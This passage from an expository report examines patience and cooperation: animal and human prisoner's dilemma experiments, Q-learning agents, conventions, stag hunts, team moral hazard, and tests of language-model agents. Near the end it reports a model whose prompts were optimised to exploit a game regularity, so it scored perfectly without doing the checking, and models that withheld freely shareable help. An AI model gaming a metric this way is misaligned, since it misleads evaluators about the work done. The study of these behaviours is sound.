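However, accumulation also changes the game, and Kefi, Bonnet and Danchin (2007), in *Accumulated gains in a prisoner's dilemma*, ask which game the players are then playing. Suppose the tit-for-tat partner begins a run of four plays by cooperating. Cooperating all four times earns the bird 16 pellets, and defecting all four times earns 12. Cooperating three times and then defecting earns the most, 18. Even a bird that cares only about the next delivery would therefore cooperate in three plays out of four, because most of the punishment for defecting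 arrives in the same delivery as the gain. The experiment still supports the idea that the timing of rewards matters, but it doesn't show that the birds became more patient. It also used a trained partner, so it shows how jays respond to reciprocity, not whether two jays would develop it by themselves.

When both birds chose freely, they did not keep cooperating. Stevens and Stephens (2004), in *The economic basis of cooperation*, gave four pairs a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, in which sustaining cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 2/3. The birds started from high levels of cooperation, but in the last third of 1,700 trials they cooperated mutually only 5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Removing the temptation to defect did more for cooperation than repetition did. In another treatment, each bird's choice affected only its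 partner's food, so a bird lost no food by helping, and the rate of mutual cooperation was 54%.

Results from other species are mixed. Rats in repeated prisoner's dilemmas mostly end up not cooperating, according to the review *Game theory in biology*, though one experiment found mutual cooperation in almost half the rounds. The rats' responses in that experiment did not match tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. In zebra finches, impulsiveness made cooperation less common but did not prevent it from emerging, according to *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*.

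### The dispute over reciprocity in nature

Biologists disagree about how much cooperation in the wild depends on reciprocity. Some think most cooperation needs no threat of punishment, because each animal does what is best for itself and others benefit as a by-product. In *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free nor based on maximal conflict*, Bshary, Zuberbühler and van Schaik give the example of seals that swim closer together where great white sharks hunt. Each seal reduces its own risk and its neighbours', so the patience threshold for this behaviour is zero.

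In other cases, one partner gives something up first, but the other has no temptation to cheat in return. A plant under attack by caterpillars may release chemicals that attract parasitic wasps. The wasps benefit by laying their eggs in the caterpillars, which kills them. The plant uses resources before it benefits, but it doesn't need to threaten the wasps. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity, and in the terms used here it involves foresight without deterrence.

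Bshary and colleagues cite six papers arguing that true reciprocity, in which each side invests on condition that the other does, is rare outside humans. Bshary co-wrote at least one of them. One proposed reason is that animals cannot keep track of past dealings with many partners. Another is that reciprocity has trouble getting started, because a mutant that helps conditionally gains nothing until it meets another conditional helper.

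Others think reciprocity looks rare largely because researchers have defined it too narrowly. Carter (2014) argues in *The reciprocity controversy* that the original, broad idea has good support, but that later authors looked for versions of tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An animal might instead respond to the general quality of a relationship, without counting individual favours. In some experiments, animals' help also depends on help they have received. Bshary and colleagues find several of these convincing, including those on rats that pull food towards a partner, vampire bats that share food, and baboons that support individuals who have groomed them. They also doubt that limited memory explains the apparent rarity of reciprocity, since many species recognise individuals and can learn from the consequences of their actions.

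Bshary and colleagues themselves expect most natural helping to involve some conflict of interest, but less than a prisoner's dilemma does. If some partners provide larger by-products than others, animals gain by choosing among them, so they also benefit from investing in being chosen. This creates a temptation to cheat where there was none. In stable groups, however, animals depend on one another's survival, so helping a partner partly benefits the helper. This reduces the temptation, much as concern for the other player lowers the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. If Bshary and colleagues are right, many natural arrangements have thresholds that are above zero but low.

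The jay experiments show that repeating a prisoner's dilemma is not enough to make an impatient animal cooperate. They cannot settle whether returning favours requires patience, because they measure how individual birds weigh food now against food later, and natural selection can produce a habit of returning favours in animals that don't think about later benefits.

### People in the laboratory

People cooperate far more readily than jays in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In laboratory experiments with people, δ is usually the chance of another round. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people cooperated more when this chance was higher. They also cooperated more in these games than in games of the same expected length with a known last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) survey the many experiments that followed, in which cooperation tends to rise with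 both the chance of another round and the reward for mutual cooperation.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, combined earlier data with new sessions involving 240 people to cover twelve versions of the game, then compared the results with those of learning programs in the same games. Defecting against a cooperator earned 50, mutual defection 25 and cooperating against a defector 12. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48, so the grim-trigger threshold was 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08 respectively. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, first for people and then for programs.

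| Reward | δ* | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 8% / 0% | 19% / 0% | 36% / 9% | 52% / 38% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 21% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 80% / 39% | 83% / 55% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 45% / 3% | 68% / 31% | 89% / 66% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated least in the top-left game, in 8% of choices, and it is the only game with a discount factor below its threshold. With a reward of 32 and a 0.75 chance of another round, people still cooperated in only 19% of choices, even though the discount factor is above the threshold and cooperation is an equilibrium.

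This is because δ* measures whether cooperating is better than defecting *if the other player cooperates too*. In that game, cooperating with a partner who plays grim trigger is worth 32/0.25 = 128, only 3 more than the 50 + 75 = 125 from defecting from the start. Against a partner who always defects, starting with cooperation is worth 87 and defecting is worth 100, a loss of 13. A player who is unsure which partner they have should therefore cooperate only if the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 13/16, or about 81%. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 40 increases the possible gain from 3 to 35 and lowers the required chance to 27%. With that higher reward, people cooperated in 60% of choices.

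Economists call this measure the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette found across experiments that people cooperate less when it is larger, but it is only a rough guide. With a reward of 32 and δ = 0.9, the required chance is a little lower, at 22%, but people cooperated in only 36% of choices. The calculation also shows that a social dilemma becomes something like a stag hunt once the players are patient enough. Cooperating is then the better choice for players who trust each other, but still a risk for those who do not.

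People's strategies suggest that much of their cooperation depended on how the other player would respond in future rounds. In the four games with rewards of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, Kasberger and colleagues estimate that 83% to 95% of players used grim trigger, tit-for-tat or variants of them. In each of these games, at most about 8% cooperated unconditionally.

### Learning programs at four discount factors

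The programs in the comparison used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here a situation was what both players had done in the previous round. After every round, the program updated the entry for the action it had just taken:

new estimate = (1−α) × old estimate + α × (payoff now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

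The learning rate α, set at 0.15, controls how quickly the estimates change. The programs usually chose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes acted at random, and did so less often as training went on. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs for each game, stopping each pair when neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or when the pair had played a billion. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

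With a reward of 40, raising the discount factor δ from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the programs' cooperation from zero to 55%. But they hardly ever cooperated at δ = 0.75, so they needed far more patience than the threshold of 0.40. People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve games, though the difference was not statistically significant in four of them.

More random exploration during training widened the differences in cooperation between games. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, cooperation rose to about 85% with a reward of 40 and 91% with a reward of 48, slightly above the human rates, but fell to about 8% with a reward of 32. So a program's discount factor alone does not predict how much it will cooperate.

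The programs also did not always cooperate for the reason the theory gives. With a reward of 48 and δ of at least 0.9, more than half learned a strategy of cooperating only in rounds after both players had defected. Two programs with this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate 50% of the time. This pattern is not an equilibrium, because either program could gain by changing its strategy. It became more common as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which explains why the cooperation rate fell from 66% to 60%. The pattern disappeared when Kasberger and colleagues trained programs with changing partners in larger groups, and grim trigger became common instead.

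Learning programs can cooperate even when the future has no weight (δ = 0) and they have no incentive to do so. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* examines a one-shot donation game, where defecting is always better. If programs start with optimistic estimates and explore too little, their estimates for the two actions can stay equal. They may then fail to discover that defecting is better, and cooperate most of the time. When the benefit is four times the cost, this can happen if they act at random in fewer than half of rounds. More exploration removes the effect.

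## Coordination, conventions and the stag hunt

Favours, public goods and reputations need patience because somebody can gain by cheating, but nobody gains by breaking a convention that everyone else follows. If every other agent in a supply chain writes dates with the day first, an agent that puts the month first will have its orders misread. The loss comes in the same round and nobody has to impose it, so the agent has a reason to conform even if it gives the future no weight.

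### Lewis's definition

According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the account in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) and the work that followed it are arguably still the received view of convention in philosophy. In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if, whenever a certain situation recurs, everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The situation must be a coordination problem with at least two solutions, in each of which a player who switches alone ends up worse off. Lewis later adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

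One of Lewis's examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, neither got through, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back, though the opposite rule would have worked almost as well. Two AI agents whose connection drops in the middle of a job face the same problem.

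Lewis's definition of a convention is stricter than the test for a critical discount factor of zero. The test requires only that no player would gain by deviating alone. Lewis also requires that nobody would be better off if somebody *else* deviated alone. He imagines party guests who all dress alike but hope that a rival will turn up in the wrong clothes. He doesn't count this as a convention, but each guest still has a reason to conform at δ = 0.

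### Focal points and precedent

A threshold of zero explains why agents stay with a convention but not how they choose one. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. Schelling called an option that stands out from the alternatives a focal point. It need not be the best option, and Lewis notes that it could even be uniquely bad, as long as people notice it and expect one another to notice it. Two agents face the same problem when each must guess what name the other has given a shared file.

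In familiar situations, the option that stands out is usually the one that worked last time. But a precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose you rang me yesterday, the line went dead and you rang back. If I ring you today and the line goes dead again, we could follow yesterday's precedent by having you ring back or by having the original caller, now me, ring back. Agents that share a resource can have the same difficulty. If one gave way last time, it may have been because it arrived second or because it had the smaller job. Lewis points out that several different precedents help, since only one reading may fit them all.

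Philosophers disagree about how much focal points explain. Margaret Gilbert objects that people have no reason to choose the option that stands out unless others will choose it too. Brian Skyrms uses evolutionary models to show that conventions can arise by chance, even when no option stands out. Robert Sugden replies that people who learn from the past must already agree on which past patterns to continue. If Sugden is right, copies of one AI model may form conventions more easily than agents from different developers, because the copies are more likely to notice the same patterns.

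### Memory without patience

Agents can form a convention by looking only at the past. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, shows how a group can learn to play a coordination game with little rationality and no common knowledge. Different people play each time, so nobody has a continuing relationship to protect. A set of lecture notes, *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), works through a simple version in which two players choose left or right and get 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. Each period has five steps:

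1. Two players come at random from a large population.
2. Each looks at a random sample of recent periods from the record of past play.
3. Each chooses the action that was more common in the sample, since that is the best reply if the next player behaves like the earlier ones. If the sample is evenly split, either action will do.
4. With a small probability ε, a player ignores the sample and chooses at random.
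5. The two new actions enter the record and the two oldest drop out.

Suppose the record holds only the four actions from the last two periods, and both players see all of it. If players choose at random only when the record is tied (ε = 0), a record of four lefts never changes. A record with three lefts and one right becomes all left within two periods, because new players choose left and the one right drops out. If both players chose left two periods ago and both chose right in the last period, the next two players choose at random. The population then settles on right 80% of the time, because the lefts are older and drop out first.

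Random choices can overturn a convention. One stray action is not enough, since three of the four actions on record still agree. Two in quick succession can split the record evenly, after which the population may settle on either left or right. When ε = 0.1, the record is uniform about 81% of the time in the long run, and is all left as often as all right. Changes become very rare when ε is small. At ε = 0.0001, a population that starts with all lefts has a 99.3% chance of being all left after a million periods.

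The players in this model give no weight to future payoffs, but they need a record of the past, which can be kept outside them in a log or a shared folder. An agent with δ = 0 can follow the convention if it can read the log. Memory and patience are therefore separate requirements, since even a patient agent has no precedent to follow if it starts every session without a record. In the proposed collusion test for electricity markets, the shortened memory could disrupt harmless conventions that the low discount factor would not affect.

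*Convention for One Thought* extends the idea of convention to a single person, whose past and future selves also need to coordinate. An agent can follow such a convention without caring about the future, for example by checking how it named yesterday's files and naming today's the same way.

### Taking turns and giving way

Taking turns in the battle of the sexes also needs memory but not patience. The players play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, so turn-taking is stable even if they place no value on future payoffs (δ = 0), unlike turn-taking in the prisoner's dilemma.

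The difficulty is keeping track of whose turn it is. If one agent loses count by one round, both will go to their own favourite one evening and to each other's the next. They will miss each other and get 0 every evening until one of them corrects the mistake. Both would do better by always going to one player's favourite. Kang's one-step agents may have failed in this game in this way.

A public signal avoids this problem. The players could use the date, or toss one coin and both follow the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a shared coin gives each player 1.5 on average. If they randomise separately with equilibrium probabilities, each averages only 2/3, because they often end up in different places.

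Patience can even undermine turn-taking. Suppose that a player refuses to go to the other's favourite, and a single refusal persuades the other to give in for ever. The player loses 1 now and gains 1 in every second round after that. Those gains are worth δ²/(1−δ²) now, so they outweigh the loss if δ is above about 0.71. A patient player therefore has a reason to refuse that a short-sighted player lacks.

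Agents that want the same resource need a rule for who gives way. Sugden suggests that people might settle on the rule that whoever already has the item keeps it. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with an item worth 2. A newcomer who gives way gets nothing, while a fight leaves each side with 1/2. A short-sighted newcomer would therefore fight, so the rule would need patience. If two agents would instead corrupt a file by writing to it at the same time, and each would lose 1, giving way would be better than clashing, and even a short-sighted agent would follow the rule. Lewis's definition of a convention would still exclude this rule, because the agent that gives way would prefer that the other agent give way.

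### How agents can get stuck hunting hares

The stag hunt is a harder case because one of its stable outcomes is worse for everyone than the other. Suppose two agents can each build a complete dataset alone, which is worth 3 to each, or each build half and combine the halves, which is worth 4 to each. An agent that builds half while the other works alone gets 0, because half a dataset is unusable.

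An agent that expects the other to hunt stag with probability q gets 4q on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hares. In a single round, hunting stag is worthwhile only if q is at least 3/4. Lewis uses this kind of confidence level to measure how difficult coordination is. Coordination is harder in larger groups. If a hunt needs ten hunters and each decides independently, hunting stag is worthwhile only if each of the other nine is at least about 97% likely to take part. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep whatever he receives if anyone doesn't. Lewis says he would not send the $10.

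Hunting stag together and each hunting hare are both equilibria of the single-round game, so agents need no patience to stay with either. Lewis counts both as conventions, but Seumas Miller disputes this for hunting hare, because a hare hunter doesn't care what the other hunter does.

Leaving the hare convention is where patience can matter. Suppose that one agent hunts stag alone once, and that this single demonstration persuades the other to hunt stag from the next round onwards. The first agent gives up 3 now and gains 1 in every later round. This is worthwhile if

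δ/(1−δ) ≥ 3,

so δ must be at least 3/4. Nobody has threatened the agent with punishment, so this is closer to foresight than to deterrence, though the benefit does depend on how the other agent responds.

It is optimistic to assume that one demonstration is enough. If the other agent needs k demonstrations in a row, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 3/4. The minimum δ is about 0.87 for two demonstrations, 0.94 for five and 0.97 for ten. If there is only one demonstration and it has a 50% chance of working, δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

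Long experience of hunting hares makes an agent especially hard to persuade. If the other agent has seen ten rounds of hare hunting and weights all past rounds equally, it would take 30 demonstrations to raise the share of stag hunting to 3/4, and the agent giving them would need a δ of about 0.99.

Only the agent that leads the change needs patience. If the other agent learns from the past, it will switch as soon as it expects a stag hunt to succeed, because switching raises its payoff in that same round. A group with one patient member could therefore escape a bad convention that a group of only myopic agents could not escape by demonstration.

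Agents can also escape by talking to each other. Lewis notes that they don't need binding promises, because a statement of intention can be enough when everyone wants to do what they said they would. In this version of the stag hunt, an agent that plans to hunt hares gets 3 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans. A principal could also instruct all its agents to switch on the same day.

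Waiting for random mistakes to change the convention is less promising. Suppose players respond to a record of eight past actions, as in Young's model. Stag and hare look equally good when six of those actions are stag. Reaching that point takes six mistakes if everyone hunts hare, but only two if everyone hunts stag. Young found that when mistakes are very rare, a population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium. Here that is the hare convention, because it is harder to leave. Short-sighted agents can keep hunting stag for a long time, but a run of mistakes can eventually push them into the worse convention, and another run is unlikely to bring them back.

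### Minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiments on this problem in large groups. In the main game, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 at the same time. Everyone benefited when the group's lowest number was higher, but anyone who chose a number above the lowest paid a penalty. The game resembles a production line that can move only as fast as its slowest worker.

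The game has seven equilibria in which everyone chooses the same number, and everyone prefers the one at 7. All seven have a critical discount factor of zero. Even so, the groups failed to coordinate on 7.

A calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose that raising the group's minimum by one is worth 2 to each player, and that raising one's own number by one costs 1. Choosing the higher number is then worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will choose it is at least 50%. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 is independently 95% likely to choose it, the chance that all of them will is only 49%. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) also attributes the results to strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the other players will do.

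The groups played the game repeatedly, but repetition gives a patient player less influence here than in a two-player stag hunt. If all 15 players are choosing 1, a player who switches to 7 incurs the penalty and leaves the minimum at 1. If the players see only the minimum, the others won't know that anyone switched. Patience alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, although economists disagree about how common such failures are outside this game.

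### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions with no central direction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created populations of 24 agents, each population running on one of four models. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a population.

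Every population settled on a single name. Populations using three of the models did so by round 15, counting rounds for the population as a whole. Those using Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

The agents mostly followed a simple rule based on the past. In a version with two names, Llama-3.1-70B agents chose the same name again 99.4% of the time if their first interaction had succeeded, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had failed. This rule works because partners change. If two agents that had just failed to match met again immediately, both would probably switch and fail again. Ashery and colleagues told the agents to maximise their accumulated points, which is not a myopic goal, and did not vary the agents' horizon. But each match earned points immediately, and an agent could follow the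 rule without giving the future any weight.

Some names became the convention more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference. In the same two-name test, agents with no history chose the letter M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from an even split. By their third interaction they chose it about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of the two letters. Each success then made M more likely in later interactions. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed which name would become the convention.

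Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly the populations kept to a convention. After a population had settled on one of two names, they added agents that always used the other. The share needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. In the population of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, 2% is a single agent. Some Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the less favoured name without any added agents.

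The payoffs cannot explain these changes, because an agent that almost always meets users of one name does best by using that name too. Language models may not choose the best reply, so a critical discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that they will keep to a convention. The two names were equally good, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a few stubborn agents could move a population to a better convention. If they could, a developer might get myopic agents out of a hare convention by programming some of them to hunt stag regardless of their immediate payoff.

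### Do conventions depend on punishment?

Some philosophers object that Lewis leaves out the role of sanctions. People who break conventions often face criticism or punishment, and Gilbert argues that a convention is partly a rule about how people *should* behave. If people followed conventions only to avoid later punishment, conventions would need patience after all.

Lewis replies with the example of driving. In the United States, the police punish people who drive on the left. But Lewis says that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, whatever the police did. The punishment is unnecessary when it supports the convention, and the danger of a collision outweighs it when it goes against the convention.

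The loss a deviator suffers by failing to match others is different from punishment because it occurs even if nobody else ever changes their behaviour in response. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a crash, and an agent that sends a message in the wrong format fails to communicate because the recipient can't read it. Punishment requires others to respond, usually in a later round, so a myopic agent would ignore it.

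Some customs that people call conventions fail this test. Gilbert gives the example of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party. If a guest saves effort by not writing and the only drawback is fewer future invitations, a short-sighted guest will stop writing.

One of Lewis's examples combines both kinds of loss. He describes a few large sellers that keep their prices in line by following a price leader, without any explicit agreement. A seller that charges more than the others immediately loses customers, and one that charges less provokes retaliation. If undercutting is profitable until the others retaliate, only the fear of retaliation keeps the price high, so short-sighted sellers would undercut one another. They could still follow a convention about which day to announce new prices.

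## Teams with a shared goal, and work that pays off later

In economics, a team is a group whose members all want the same thing, whereas people with a reason to follow the same convention may still want different things. Team members play a common-payoff game in which each may know something the others don't and communication may be costly. Marschak and Radner drafted part of the theory of such groups in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958), and published their book on it in 1972. Pratt and Zeckhauser, summarising the theory, note that team members automatically have an incentive to cooperate because they fully share their interests.

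### Why a team does not need deterrence

The joint plan with the highest common payoff is a stage equilibrium. If one member departs from it, the result is another joint plan, which cannot have a higher common payoff, so the member gains nothing. In the notation used for the critical discount factor, d is no greater than v for any member, so δ* is 0.

The same argument covers teams whose members know different things. Each member's part of the plan is then a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, such as "release the program if its tests pass." If one member could raise the team's expected payoff by changing its own rule, the plan wasn't the best one.

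Deterrence would not work in such a team anyway. Punishing a member means lowering its payoff, which lowers everyone else's by the same amount.

The team still has to find a good plan, and how well it does depends largely on what each member knows. Suppose two agents each test one half of a program, and each half works with probability 0.8, independently of the other. The first agent decides whether to release the program, which is worth 1 to the team if both halves work and −2 if either fails. If the first agent knows only its own results, it releases the program whenever its half works, and the team's expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.32. If the second agent reports its results, the first releases the program only when both halves work, and the expected payoff rises to 0.64. The report is therefore worth sending if doing so reduces the team's payoff by less than 0.32. Because the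 agents share a goal, the second has no reason to lie, however short-sighted it is.

Dividing up the work can also be difficult, especially for copies of the same model. If two copies must edit different files and nothing distinguishes them, the best rule they can share is to choose at random, which works half the time, like the coin toss in the pure coordination game. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that the best shared rule is always an equilibrium. If one copy could improve the result by choosing some action more often, all the copies could improve it by shifting slightly towards that action, so the shared rule would not be the best. Choosing at random is therefore stable, although the team would do twice as well if a label assigned the first file to one of the copies.

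### Deterrence and foresight

Teamwork needs patience unless the benefits arrive in the same round as the work. Suppose two agents with identical interests can write a manual together, and each loses 1 now and gains 3 in the next round. They need a δ of at least 1/3, just as the lone agent writing documentation did.

This is foresight, which differs from deterrence because it would still give agents a reason to cooperate if nothing they did now could change what the others do later. In that case, an agent would have no reason to lend computing capacity to another principal's agent, because future loans would no longer depend on its behaviour. The agents writing the manual would still have a reason to write it, because it would be just as useful.

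Foresight can require more patience than many agreements between rivals do. If the benefit of 3 arrives after ten rounds instead of one, δ must be at least 0.90. If a round is a single action by a software agent and the benefit is 1,000 actions away, δ must be about 0.999. Small, lasting benefits also require patience. If writing a manual lowers the payoff by 1 now and raises it by 0.1 in every later round, the manual is worth writing only if δ is at least 0.91.

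Some projects need both the patience to wait for a delayed benefit and the patience that makes a threat to end cooperation effective. Suppose that two agents can each pay 1 in every round, and that each payment brings both agents 0.8 in the next round. If both care about their total payoff, a payment costs them 1 and brings them 1.6 a round later, so they pay if δ is at least 0.625. If each cares only about its own payoff, a payment returns at most 0.8 to the agent that makes it, so only the threat of ending the arrangement can make it pay. With grim trigger, δ must then be at least about 0.72, and the increase over 0.625 is the extra patience needed for deterrence.

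A rule that sets δ to 0 stops both the loans and the manual. It would stop the manual even if the two agents had the same principal, unless someone rewarded them today for its later value. A rule aimed only at deterrence would have to make agents ignore how others might respond to them while still caring about next week.

### When a shared reward does not make a team

Agents that share a reward may still have different interests, because each bears the burden of its own effort. Economists use the term moral hazard for people doing too little when effort is hard on them and others cannot observe it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) studied this problem in groups that are paid for what they produce together.

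For example, suppose two agents produce an output equal to their total effort, and each agent's cost is a²/2, where a is its effort. The pair does best if each agent chooses an effort of 1, which yields an output of 2 at a total cost of 1. But if they split the output equally, each gets only half of what its extra effort produces, so it chooses an effort of 1/2. The surplus after costs falls from 1 to 0.75. Ten agents with equal shares each choose an effort of 0.1 and achieve only 19% of the possible surplus. If agents can only contribute or not contribute, this becomes the public goods game, with the same patience threshold.

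Unequal shares do not solve the problem, and neither does any other rule that always pays out exactly what the group has produced. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof of Holmstrom's result, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose output falls by a small amount ε because one member worked slightly less. Nobody can tell which member it was.
2. To deter every member from doing this, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least the cost of the effort that member would have saved.
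3. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces, so each of these cuts must be about ε.
4. With n members, total pay must therefore fall by about nε. But output has fallen by only ε, and a rule that pays out exactly what the group produces can cut total pay by only ε.

One remedy is to withhold some of the output from the group. In the two-agent example, a principal could pay each agent 0.75 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, and keep the remaining 0.5. An agent that slacks off while the other works loses 0.75 to save at most 0.5, so both working is an equilibrium even if they care only about the current round. However, this turns the social dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because reaching the target alone would take 2 in effort and earn only 0.75.

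Holmstrom concludes that the principal's new role is to run incentive schemes that do not balance the budget. AI developers have an advantage here because the rewards they give in training don't come out of a fixed sum. A developer could credit each of the two agents with the whole output instead of half, and each would then choose an effort of 1.

Better measurement can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a rule can usually pay out the whole output and achieve efficient effort if the output has enough dimensions. Two dimensions are enough when three or more members each choose one level of effort.

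Repetition is another remedy, but it makes patience necessary again. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) examines when groups that produce together repeatedly can reach efficient effort without an outsider to absorb the difference. The answer depends on the kind of private information the members have.

### Language models and costly help

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmstrom's problem into a game and tested 18 models on it. Each of two agents has a case with several options, one of them unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks loses 0.10 and the chance to answer its own question, worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning before both agents choose an option. A correct choice earns an agent 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

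Malenfant works out the equilibria assuming that an agent chooses correctly only if its partner has checked and warned it. Each agent gets 0.55 if both check and 0.35 if neither does. If only one checks, it gets −0.10, and its partner, which answers its own question instead, gets 0.50. This is a stag hunt in which checking is worthwhile only if the other agent is at least 90% likely to check.

Raising the cost of checking changes the kind of game. Above 0.15, an agent does better by leaving the checking to its partner, but up to 0.30 both are still better off if both check. Between these two costs the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and for a checking cost of k the formula for the critical discount factor gives

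δ* = (k − 0.15)/0.15.

The threshold is 0 at a cost of 0.15, 1/3 at 0.20, 2/3 at 0.25 and 1 at 0.30. A modest rise in the cost of helping can therefore turn a group that needs no patience into one that needs a lot.

At the original cost of 0.10, both agents chose correctly in every game with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in 78% of games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was 22% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and zero for Anthropic's Fable 5. Eleven of the fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, succeeded in at most 1.2% of games. These models failed at different points. Gemma-2-2B checked 78% of the time but shared useful information in only 9% of cases, while Mistral NeMo 12B rarely produced a valid answer.

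Sol kept checking at costs where a self-interested agent would have stopped. It checked 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, which is roughly what a team maximising its joint score would do. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this, since the game ended once the agents had made their choices.

Sol behaved differently when Malenfant fixed the partner's actions and varied the agent's share of the team reward. With a checking cost of 0.10, the agent benefits from checking only if it gets at least 45% of that reward, although the total benefit is the same at any share. Sol always checked when it would have gained 0.05 by doing so and never when it would have lost 0.05. Opus checked in 46% of the decisions where checking would have left it worse off, and Fable in 98%, even though both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly. They sometimes explained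 that protecting the other agent from the unsafe option came first.

A high success rate doesn't prove that agents cooperated. When an automatic method rewrote Muse Spark's prompts to raise its score, Muse Spark's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the model almost stopped checking. The new prompts relied on the fact that the option with the highest stated value in the game was always unsafe. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, the success rate fell to zero.

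### Language models and free help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, studied agents that lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model start with 100 pieces of information divided among them and work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but all agents are prompted to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

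The best policy is simply to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as you can. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average, and Yadav and colleagues use that average as the ceiling.

Cooperation here needs almost no patience. Sending a piece has no effect on the sender's own revenue, so even a selfish agent gains nothing by refusing. The pieces usually complete a task only in the next round, so an agent with a δ of 0 would be indifferent to sending them. An agent that wanted to raise the group's revenue would send them if it put any weight on the future.

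The table shows the share of the ceiling that each model reached, averaged over five runs. In the second and third columns of results, a program took over either the requests or the replies. The last two columns show how much two changes to the original experiment raised or lowered the number of completed tasks.

| Model | Original | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus |
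|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2.4% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +5.9% | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% |
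| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +64.4% | +20.3% |

A model's general ability did not predict its score. OpenAI's o3 completed about a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini.

Automating one side of the exchange helps to separate unwillingness from incompetence. If a program answers every request truthfully, an agent can fail only by asking for the wrong things or not submitting its tasks. With this help, o3 reached 94.9% of the ceiling, so it could do the work. When a program made all the requests and the agents mainly had to send the pieces, o3 reached only 15.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting.

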